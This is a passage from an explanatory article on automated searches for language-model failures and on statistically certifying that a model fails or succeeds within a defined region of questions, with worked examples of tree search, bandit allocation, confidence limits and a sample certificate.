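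The questions form a tree, in which each new question branches off from an earlier one. To decide which branch to extend, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing software. For each branch v, it counts the questions tried so far, N(v), and the failures among them, E(v). It then extends the branch with the highest score:

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

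Here u is the point in the tree from which v branches off. The first term is the branch's observed failure rate. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for branches with few questions, and β sets its strength.

Suppose β is 1 and the program has tried 50 questions below u. Branch A has 6 failures in 10 questions, so it scores 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23. Branch B has no failures in 2 questions, but its larger bonus gives it a score of 1.40, so the program tries B next. If the model answers that question correctly too, B's score drops to 1.14 and the program returns to A. The program uses the same rule to choose between the broad and local searches.

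Each question needs a reliable official answer, so the program only uses questions with a definite answer. The writer can run Python code and search the web to work out the official answer. The tested model then answers the question, and GPT-5.2 compares its answer with the official one.

After the search, the program groups the failures by type of error. The tested model can fail two questions on the same topic for different reasons, so a language model first describes each error. The program turns each question and its description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar failures close together. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups and sets aside failures that belong to none.

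Finally, the program looks for each group's boundary by picking a few failures from its center and a few from its edge, and pairing each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. A language model uses these examples to describe the weakness. One group concerned database design. When asked for a library database that would avoid inconsistent updates, the tested model created a separate table for authors but also kept an author column in the table of books.

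### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on questions derived from five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and truthfulness. The program was limited to 100 new questions for each model on each benchmark. Error rates ranged from 31% for gpt-oss-20b on questions derived from SuperGLUE, the language benchmark, to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B on questions derived from MBPP, the programming benchmark.

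For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rates were 71% to 90%, compared with 35% to 67% for two earlier automated methods. The comparison isn't quite fair, since one of the two, PAIR, was designed to get around models' safety training.

Huang and colleagues also varied parts of the program and found that searching deeper in the tree raised the error rate on four of the five benchmarks. Questions that the writer built with Python or web searches exposed more failures than simple perturbations of existing questions. Changing the balance between broad and local search had no consistent effect.

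Five people checked a sample of the questions. They judged 93.6% of the official answers correct and agreed with GPT-5.2's marking every time. That is a good result for automatically written questions, but the 6.4% with doubtful official answers could still make up about a fifth of a model's apparent failures, if the model fails 31% of questions and all the doubtful ones count as failures.

The groups seem meaningful. When people saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But for the five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of failures belonged to no group.

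The groups also depended on the clustering algorithm's settings. Huang and colleagues found that pairs of failures grouped together under at least one setting were grouped together under 55% to 82% of settings on average, depending on the model. They consider this stable, but for the model with the lowest figure, the average pair was split up under nearly half of the settings.

### Were the failures repeated?

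ProbeLLM tests a model on each question only once, and Huang and colleagues report no repeat attempts. Their theoretical analysis assumes that failures are not isolated chance events, but some of the failures would probably disappear on a second attempt because of regression to the mean.

Trying each question only once also makes the boundary harder to locate. If a model has an even chance of answering each of two similar questions correctly, half the time it will pass one and fail the other. A language model asked to explain the difference will probably come up with a reason, even though the difference is due to chance.

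Huang and colleagues offer a proof that local search can confirm a weakness. They show that if a model has some minimum chance of failing each variant of a question it failed, testing enough variants will almost certainly produce at least one more failure. The proof is correct, but one more failure is a very low standard for confirming a weakness. A model that fails 10% of questions on every topic would fail at least one of 20 variants 88% of the time.

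A group of failures on different questions is stronger evidence, even with one attempt at each, because a region's failure rate is an average over questions. But the tester also needs to know how many similar questions the model answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2's groups contained about 11 failures on average. The failure rate would be 92% if the program had asked 12 questions of that kind, but 11% if it had asked 100. ProbeLLM counts successes along each branch of the tree, but it groups only the failures. One group can contain failures from several branches, so these counts don't give a failure rate for the group.

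### Counting the successes

The same problem affects any method that sorts only failures. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of question | Failures | Questions asked | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Roman numerals | 10 | 12 | 83% |

Looking only at failures can make one weakness, such as unit conversion, seem bigger than another when it isn't. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues derived their 17 types of error from a sample of about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset. The second most common type was leaving out something the question required. This ranking can help a developer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't show how often models make this mistake on questions where they could make it.

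*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by starting with every question in a benchmark, including those the tested model got right. A language model names the skill each question tests. The method then groups similar skills and keeps dividing each group until it reaches single questions. The result is a tree with broad skills at the top and narrower ones further down. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

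At each point in the tree, the program tests whether the model's success rate is significantly below a threshold chosen by the tester. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model gets 45% of a group right. If the group has 40 questions, a model with a true success rate of 60% would score 45% or lower only 4% of the time, so the group counts as weak. With 20 questions, this would happen 13% of the time, which is too often to count the group as weak.

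A group can also look weak because one part of it is weak. A model might do badly on algebra overall because it fails abstract algebra, although it handles basic operations well. The program therefore reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are weak too, and otherwise searches further down the tree.

Zeng and colleagues then used the tree to predict failures on new questions, placing each question by the skill it tested. The models' success rates in the groups identified as weak were generally below the threshold. This is better evidence than Huang and colleagues' human ratings, which show only that a description fits the failures already found.

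EvalTree can't find a weakness that the benchmark has no questions about, and it doesn't write new questions to find where a weakness ends. It also tests many groups without correcting for the number of tests, although testers can compensate by adjusting the threshold.

Even when a region's low score is measured correctly, the cause may be how the replies were judged. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, the tree showed GPT-4 ranking below much weaker models on prompts about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of those prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

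### The failure rate depends on the search

A program that looks for failures will ask more of the questions that a model is likely to fail. The failure rate during the search therefore describes the model and the search together. In ProbeLLM, changing only the model that wrote the questions made a large difference to the average error rate:

| Tested model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions | Llama-3.3-70B wrote the questions |
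|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Llama may have written harder questions or more wrong answer keys. Either way, neither column gives a model's failure rate on a defined class of questions.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) compared a directed search for failures with a random one, using assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. One model chose a type of reasoning to test, such as working out who said something, and a second wrote a question that required it. A third scored the assistant's reply from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or lower on either counted as a failure. The first model used these results to choose what to test next.

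On five transcripts, the directed search found failures in 7.1% of replies, compared with 2.9% when the program chose the types of reasoning at random. Neither figure is the failure rate users would see, because users choose their own questions.

The program marks a type of reasoning as "dead" after four questions without a failure. Four questions are too few to conclude much, since a type with a 20% failure rate would produce no failures in all four 41% of the time.

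Khairy and colleagues published 1,047 failures along with 1,962 demanding questions that the assistants answered well. These successes help locate the boundaries of a failure region, but the published set can't be used to calculate a failure rate because it leaves out most of the successes. Failures make up 35% of the set, whereas the three assistants failed only 5.2%, 10.1% and 15.3% of the questions during the full search. Those rates imply that the full search included about 10,000 questions.

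In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further by training the question writer with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The writer saw a photograph and earned a reward for each valid question that another model answered incorrectly. It earned more if the question differed from earlier ones in meaning and in its opening words, and it received a penalty for invalid questions.

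When the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B was both writer and target, training raised the failure rate from 32.2% to 47.6%. Without the rewards for variety, the rate reached 66.7%, because the writer kept repeating a few successful templates, such as questions that begin "How many". People agreed with the automatic judgment of whether an answer was wrong only 75% of the time, so these rates include marking errors.

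Training uncovered possible regions that the other methods missed, including detecting damage and recognizing how parts connect. Some weaknesses also appeared in larger models. The failure rate on sign recognition was 57.5% for the 3-billion-parameter target and 49.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. On spotting fine differences, the rate fell from 58.2% to 12.2%.

### The 124 failures that five models shared

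Khairy and colleagues gave each of their 1,047 questions to the models that had not yet tried it, to find out which failures were specific to one model. The five models were DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and three from OpenAI. All five failed 124 of the questions, which the researchers call universal failures.

The evidence for each of these questions is only one failure per model. The model that originally failed a question was not asked it again, so one of the five failures is the one that put the question on the list. The other four came from new attempts and are better evidence. If the models' failures had been unrelated, their published failure rates imply that all five would have failed about 38 questions, far fewer than the 124 that all five did fail.

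The questions could be hard for all the models, or the scoring could be wrong. The same evaluator scored every reply, so if it misread a transcript, it could have marked five good answers as failures. In a separate test, 85% of the replies it marked as failures were real failures. That test included many deliberately poor answers, so the share could be lower in a search where real failures are rare. Confirming the 124 would take several new attempts per model and a person to read the transcripts.

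### Correcting for the choice of questions

A tester can sometimes estimate the true failure rate from a search that favored hard questions. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) points out that choosing the questions a model is least certain about will probably make the model look worse than it is. The paper's solution is to choose questions at random but with unequal probabilities, and give less weight to those that were more likely to be chosen.

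Suppose a region has 1,000 questions, of which 100 look hard and 900 look easy. The tester draws 60 at random from each group and finds 36 failures among the hard ones and 3 among the easy ones. The raw failure rate is 39/120, or 32.5%. But each hard question had a 60/100 chance of selection and each easy one had a 60/900 chance, so the tester divides the failures by these probabilities:

(36/0.6 + 3/0.0667) / 1,000 = (60 + 45) / 1,000 = 10.5%

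Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces it to work from 1952. Kossen and colleagues use more elaborate weights that stay valid when earlier results influence the choice of the next question. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and used a language model to choose which questions to label.

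The correction works only if every question in the region had a known chance of selection above zero. Nobody knows the probability that a language model will invent a particular question, so the correction can't fix the failure rates from ProbeLLM or the meeting search. To get failure rates for those regions, the tester has to define each region and draw new questions from it.

### Dividing a fixed budget

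A search may produce more candidate regions than the tester can examine thoroughly. Dividing the questions equally among them wastes many on regions where it is already clear whether the model is weak. ProbeLLM's scoring rule also wastes questions, because it favors the branches with the highest failure rates. It would keep testing a region where the model fails 90% of the time, even though that region is clearly hard.

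Statisticians study such choices as bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payoffs. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares the usual version to a contest, where the goal is to find the best options, and its own version to an exam, where the goal is to find which options pass a threshold. Sorting regions into weak and not weak is a problem of the second kind.

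Their method first tries each option once. After that, it always tries the option with the smallest value of

√n × (|p̂ − τ| + ε)

where n is the number of tries so far, p̂ is the observed success rate, τ is the threshold and ε is a margin that the tester chooses. The value is small for a region that has had few questions or whose success rate is close to the threshold, which are the regions where another question is most useful.

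Suppose a tester calls a region weak if the model's success rate is below 50%, and can afford 220 questions for four regions. Each question is new and gets one attempt. For simplicity, ε is 0 and the observed rates equal the true ones. After ten questions per region, the values are:

| Region | Success rate | Distance from 50% | Value after 10 questions | Final number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
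| A | 10% | 0.4 | 1.26 | 10 |
| B | 30% | 0.2 | 0.63 | 40 |
| C | 60% | 0.1 | 0.32 | 160 |
| D | 90% | 0.4 | 1.26 | 10 |

Region C has the smallest value, so it gets the next questions. Its value reaches 0.63 after 40 questions, and from then on B and C share the remaining questions. When B has had 40 questions and C 160, all four values are 1.26 and the budget is used up. Each region's number of questions is then proportional to 1/distance², so halving the distance from the threshold quadruples the questions a region needs.

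With an equal split of 55 questions each, the tester would put at least one region on the wrong side about 7% of the time, nearly always region C. With the split in the table, the chance is about 1%. In practice, the observed rates would fluctuate, especially at first, so the split would not match the table exactly. Locatelli and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, no method can do much better in general.

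The margin ε matters when a region's success rate is almost exactly at the threshold. Without it, that region could use up nearly the whole budget. With ε at 0.05, the tester accepts either verdict for any region with a success rate between 45% and 55%, so the method moves on to other regions sooner.

Locatelli and colleagues try to avoid even one mistake. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead aims to minimize the expected number of regions placed on the wrong side of the threshold. That suits a developer who wants a mostly correct list of weaknesses to investigate, because one borderline region matters less when there are many others. Both methods sort regions by observed success rates, so a region on the weak side still needs a separate test before the tester can certify it as hard.

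## What does it take to certify a region as hard?

To certify a region as hard, a tester fixes the region, draws new questions from it, and uses the results to state how hard it is at a given confidence level. The simplest certificate needs only 59 questions. If a model fails one attempt at each, the tester can be 95% confident that the model's average success rate in the region is below 5%. But that doesn't show that most of the questions are hard for the model, and no practical sample from a large region can show that all of them are.

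### Four conditions

The tester first needs a fixed region and a way to draw questions from it. For example, the region could be multiplying two four-digit numbers without zeros, with a program picking each of the eight digits at random from 1 to 9. That makes 9⁸, or about 43 million, equally likely questions. A program that favored small digits would produce the same questions in different proportions, which could change the model's average success rate.

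Second, the questions must be fresh, as in any confirmation, and the tester can't adjust the region after seeing the new results. If the model does well on numbers with repeated digits and the tester excludes them, the tester must draw a new sample for the narrower region.

Third, the configuration must stay the same throughout, with a new session for each attempt.

Finally, someone has to check the official answers. Suppose the marked results put the success rate below 1%, but 6.4% of the official answers are doubtful, as in ProbeLLM's questions. The true success rate could then be as high as 7.4%. A program can calculate the answers to multiplication questions, and in other subjects the sample is often small enough for a person to check every question. That person should reject faulty questions before seeing the model's replies, because otherwise they might look harder for faults in the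 questions that the model got right.

### Average, most or all?

"This region is hard for the model" can mean that the average success rate is low, that most questions have a low success probability p, or that every question does. The first two can be true when the third is false. Suppose every question in one region has p = 0.05, while in another the model always gets 5% of the questions right and never gets the rest right. Both averages are 5%, so one attempt per question can't distinguish the regions. But with 59 attempts at each question, the model would solve about 95% of the questions in the first region at least once, and still only 5% of those in the second.

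A company deciding whether to use a model for single attempts needs to know the average p across questions. If it plans to retry failed questions, it also needs to know how p varies between questions.

### What straight failures establish

Let μ be the average of p over the region. One attempt at a randomly drawn question succeeds with probability μ, however much p varies. If a model fails one attempt at each of 59 independently drawn questions, the formula for a single question therefore applies to the average:

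(1 − μ)⁵⁹ = 0.05, which gives μ = 0.0495

To see what this implies about individual questions, let q be the share of questions with p above 0.05. Those questions alone contribute at least 0.05q to the average, so

q ≤ μ / 0.05

By Markov's inequality, if μ is 0.0495, up to 99% of the questions could have p just above 0.05, with p = 0 for the rest. After 299 failures on 299 questions, the upper limit on μ falls to 0.00997, so at most 20% of the questions can have p above 0.05.

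The tester can instead repeat each question, which is called nested sampling. Suppose the model fails all 59 attempts at each of 59 questions, or 3,481 attempts in all. A question with p above 0.05 would fail 59 times in a row with probability at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. Even if all the other questions always fail, the chance that a randomly drawn question fails all its attempts is at most

(1 − q) + 0.0485q = 1 − 0.9515q

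If a fraction q of the region's questions have a success probability p above 0.05, the probability that the model fails every attempt on all 59 sampled questions is at most (1 − 0.9515q)⁵⁹. Setting this bound equal to 0.05 gives q = 0.052, so with 95% confidence, at least 94.8% of the region's questions have a p of 0.05 or less.

| Test in which every attempt fails | Attempts | Upper limit on average success | Minimum share of questions with p ≤ 0.05 |
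|---|---|---|---|
| 59 questions, once each | 59 | 4.95% | 1% |
| 299 questions, once each | 299 | 0.997% | 80% |
| 59 questions, 59 times each | 3,481 | 4.95% | 94.8% |
| 1,150 questions, once each | 1,150 | 0.26% | 94.8% |

Extra attempts at the same 59 questions don't lower the upper limit on the model's average success rate across the region. The model might always succeed on just under 5% of the region, and the 59 questions could all fall outside that part, so repeating those questions would never reveal it.

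1,150 single attempts support the claim about most questions as well as the 3,481 nested ones do. Repeating questions therefore reduces the number of questions to write and check, but not the number of attempts. It also shows which questions are hard.

In practice, some questions will produce a success. Suppose a tester tries 100 questions 59 times each, and the model succeeds at least once on eight of them. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 8 in 100 is 14%. Dividing by 0.9515 gives 14.7%, so at least 85% of the questions in the region have a p of 0.05 or less. This figure is cautious because a question with p = 0.02 will usually produce a success in 59 attempts and count against the claim.

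### Why a sample can't cover every question

The multiplication region includes 1,111 × 1,111, which equals 1,234,321. A model might have memorized such a neat result while failing almost everything else. If that were the only one of the 43 million questions it answered correctly, a tester would have to sample about 41 million of them to have a 95% chance of including it.

In a small region, the tester can try every question. If a region has 80 questions and the model fails all 59 attempts at each, 4,720 attempts in total, the tester can claim that p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below 0.05 on every question. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the tester makes the claim only if the model fails every attempt at every question. If even one question had a p of 0.05 or more, the model would fail all 59 attempts at it less than 5% of the time, so the tester would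 make a false claim less than 5% of the time.

A tester can sometimes avoid sampling for a single question. Nazeri and colleagues search through a model's possible replies to a prompt and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they find. Even a partial total is a guaranteed lower limit on the chance of harm. By the same reasoning, if the wrong replies to a question have a total probability of at least 97%, p is at most 3%, with no confidence level needed. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and is most practical for short answers.

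### The design effect

Repeated attempts at one question are independent if the tester starts afresh each time. As evidence about the region, though, they resemble one another because they share that question's difficulty. The correlation between two attempts at the same randomly drawn question is

r = Var[p(x)] / (μ(1 − μ))

Here r is the share of the total variance that Wang calls data noise. If every question has the same p, r is 0. If the model always passes some questions and always fails the others, r is 1.

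With n attempts per question, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for the same number of attempts at different questions. Statisticians call the ratio the design effect, and it is the same divisor that applied to correlated attempts at a single question:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)r

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive it by adding up the variances and covariances of the attempts. Each of the n attempts has variance μ(1 − μ), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs has covariance rμ(1 − μ). The variance of the number of successes is therefore

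nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)r]

In the earlier region, where equal numbers of questions have success probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.02, r is about 0.58. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 60 questions, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.58, or 6.2, so the 600 attempts give about as much information as 97 attempts at different questions. Even unlimited attempts at those 60 questions would be equivalent to only 60/r, or about 104, attempts at different questions.

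Bay and Yearick found values of r between 0.41 and 0.61 in records of Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks. For estimating a benchmark average, 10,000 attempts at one problem therefore gave about as much information as two attempts at different problems. These are older models, but the calculation works for any set of repeated attempts.

They also checked whether a small model's success rate on a given problem changed between sessions. It hardly did, and the correlation due to such changes was about 0.0007. This supports treating fresh attempts at one question as independent, at least when the model and the system running it stay the same.

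If every attempt fails, the results contain no variation from which to estimate r. So the tester can't use the design effect to work out how many independent failures 3,481 straight failures are equivalent to, and should use the nested argument instead.

### A hierarchical model

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, apply the same idea to agents that carry out tasks with tools. Their model has three levels: a scenario, such as a bank with its software; tasks within the scenario; and repeated attempts at each task. Drawing a task at random determines p, and each attempt then succeeds with probability p. For M tasks with N attempts each, the variance of the average success rate is

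Var[p(x)] / M + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / (MN)

More attempts reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated results for 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times. The average success rate was 48.25%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. If they had treated the 400 attempts as separate tasks, they would have reported a standard error of 2.5 points.

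The third level matters if a generator fills in templates. Suppose it has ten templates and changes only the names and numbers. A sample of 299 questions can certify the region "questions from these ten templates". But for a claim about the wider subject, the sample size is only ten, because the units are the templates.

The same paper shows how an average can hide changes on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on ThinkingBox-Bench, the set of office tasks described earlier. In the banking scenario, average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The observed success rate rose on 69 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7, though some of these changes will be noise. Across the scenarios, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already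 do, so most of its persistent weaknesses probably remained.

### Certificates of success

Most published certificates concern success. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) tested a system that tracks the order of five items as a series of events rearranges them. A small trained component reads the events from inside a language model, and a separate program keeps track of the order. Each test window contained 43,687 events, and the system passed only if it read all of them correctly.

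The system passed all 299 windows, which puts its pass rate on new windows above 99.0031% with 95% confidence. The target was 99%, and a single failure would have put the lower limit below that. When Lee repeated the test on another machine with 299 new windows, the system passed 298, and the lower limit fell to 98.4%. Lee then planned a third test with 473 windows, enough to allow one failure. The system passed 472, for a lower limit of 99.001%.

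A system with a true pass rate of 99.8% would fail at least one of 299 windows 45% of the time, so the miss doesn't show that the second machine was worse. But repeating a test until it succeeds is a form of optional stopping, so it matters that Lee reported all three results separately.

In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) certify a model's ability to answer questions about information in its prompt. Their method, first called QuaCer-C and later LLMCert-C, starts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. A program picks a random chain of links and turns it into a question, such as which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for people with another. It adds passages containing the necessary facts, may include a distracting passage, and can shuffle the order.

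The region is everything this program can produce. The tester draws independent questions from it, counts the right answers and calculates a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the average success rate. The lower end of the interval certifies a minimum for that rate, and the upper end can certify failure.

### Turning a success certificate around

To certify failure, the tester swaps successes and failures in the formula. A system that passes all 299 of 299 questions has a success rate above 99.0031%, so a model that fails all 299 has one below 0.9969%. The same swap applies to Lee's plan for 473 windows, where one success in 473 questions puts the average just below 1%. The larger test is more likely to certify a hard region because it allows one success. If the true average is 0.2%, the model has a 55% chance of failing all 299 questions and a 76% chance of succeeding on at most one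 of 473.

Results in Lee's paper can be used this way. Without visible reasoning, a 0.8-billion-parameter model read 296 of 299 single events correctly, but gave the right order after two events in only 2 of 299 windows. Its average success rate on two-event windows is therefore below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Blind guessing would do about as well, because five items have 120 possible orders. A 27-billion-parameter model got 3 of 100 right, which gives an upper limit of 7.6%.

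The same formula can certify success or failure, but errors in the test affect the two differently. A lost reply or a wrong answer key usually makes the system look worse, which leaves a certificate of success safe but can produce a false certificate of failure. The tester should therefore count every blank, cut-off or unreadable reply as a success when calculating the limit, so that those replies can't be the reason a region qualifies as hard.

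Some existing certificates give evidence of failure. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) tested whether models choose a suitable tool from a catalog after a program adds misleading entries. In 1,000 trials, the upper limit on the success rate was about 20% for the two most damaging kinds of entry. On the original catalog, the models' lower limits were between 69% and 75%.

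Part of the drop comes from counting a trial as a success only if the model chose well in all ten rounds. A model with an independent 85% chance of choosing well in each round would pass only about 20% of trials. With one round per trial, the upper limits for those two kinds of entry were 50% and 55%. A certificate therefore has to specify what counts as one success.

### Does the result depend on the generator?

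The upper limit depends on how the test entries are generated. In the tool-selection study by Yeon and colleagues, a program wrote new misleading entries in response to the model's previous choice. When they removed this feedback but kept the same number of rounds, the upper limit for one kind of entry rose from 20% to 37%. Each limit is valid for its own generator, but neither is the failure rate users would see with an ordinary catalog.

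A certificate can still apply to a somewhat different mix of questions. Suppose the model's average success rate under the generator is μ, and no question is more than k times as likely in a user's work as under the generator. The model's average success rate on the user's questions is at most kμ, because each question's contribution grows by a factor of at most k. With μ below 1% and k = 5, that average is below 5%. The bound doesn't cover questions the generator can't produce.

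### What if the tester tried many regions?

Certifying a region as hard takes two sets of questions, one to find the region and another to test it. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* to certify prompts that tell a model how to block malicious requests. They generated 20 candidate prompts with training data, then tested them on separate certification data. For each prompt, they calculated an upper limit on the share of attacks it would miss, using the Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. Every certified prompt met its target on a third set of data that they had left untouched until the end.

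A tester can treat candidate regions the way Jawad and colleagues treat candidate prompts. To certify together that 20 regions each have an average success rate below 5%, the tester needs 117 straight failures in each region. If the tester uses the search results to choose one region and certifies only that one, 59 are enough. In either case, the report should say how many regions the tester tried to certify and how many qualified. Jawad and colleagues could certify none of the 20 prompts on their fixed list in 4 of 12 settings, and a tester has to accept that no region may qualify either.

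*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) reports a certificate that uses the same data both to choose the candidate confidence thresholds and to calculate the limits. This makes fuller use of the data, but the paper gives an exact guarantee only for a version that splits the data.

Jawad and colleagues also tried a method that reuses certification data during the search. The method gives the search only limited information about the results and stops when repeated use would make the guarantee unreliable. This helps when labeled examples are scarce, but for a tester with a question generator, drawing new questions is simpler.

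### Could another prompt succeed?

A failure certificate applies only to the configuration tested, and changing that configuration can reverse the result. When Lee let the 27-billion-parameter model write out intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 two-event windows right instead of 3. Its certified success rate would be below 7.6% without the steps and above 91% with them.

Feedback can have a similar effect. LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, asked each of four models to translate 151 descriptions into a formal language for engineering designs. A checking program accepted 51% of the first attempts. After the models revised their work using its error messages, it accepted all 604 designs. Acceptance shows that a design follows the language's rules, but not that it matches the description.

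This objection matters mainly to a tester who claims the model lacks an ability. That tester should find the best prompt, tools and thinking budget on one set of questions, then use that combination to certify the region on fresh ones.

### When does a certificate expire?

A certificate is no longer valid after a lasting update to the model. Jawad and colleagues warn that changes in the users, the attacks or the judging model can also invalidate their certificate. Lee recommends running a new test on the system that people will use.

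Repeating a test can be cheap. Lee's 473-window test took 54 minutes on one graphics card and cost $0.63, although the model was small. For a commercial model, the tester can use the same generator to draw new questions after each update rather than reuse the old ones, which the developer may have used to train the new version.

### A model certificate

A certificate should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. *Lumos* (2025), a system for specifying certificates, includes examples in plain language. One describes how to draw a drug and two diseases from a medical database, how to word the question, and which answer is right. It also specifies 1,000 samples at 95% confidence.

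Here is an invented certificate for the multiplication region. The testers chose four regions to certify, so they calculated each limit at 98.75% confidence. With 48 successes in 400 attempts, the upper limit on the average success probability is just over 16%, which they rounded up to 17%. By Markov's inequality, at most 17/50, or 34%, of the questions can have a success probability of 0.5 or more.

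> From November 16 to 22, 2026, we tested version 4.1 of Model M on multiplying two four-digit numbers without zeros. We used the developer's API at temperature 1, without tools and with a limit of 8,000 tokens per reply, including thinking. The prompt was "Calculate the product and give only the final number." After fixing this region, we used a program to draw 400 new questions from it uniformly at random, and a second program confirmed the answers. The model attempted each question once, in a new session, and we spread the attempts evenly over the seven days. Its results on control questions stayed normal. The model gave 45 right answers and three blank replies, which we counted as right. We conclude that its average success rate in this region is below 17%, and that it is more likely to fail than to succeed on at least 66% of the questions. We tested four regions and report all four results,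 and our limits for all of them hold together with 95% confidence. We do not claim that every question in the region is hard, or that the model would fail with another prompt, more tokens for thinking or a calculator. This certificate expires when the developer updates the model or the control results show a lasting change.
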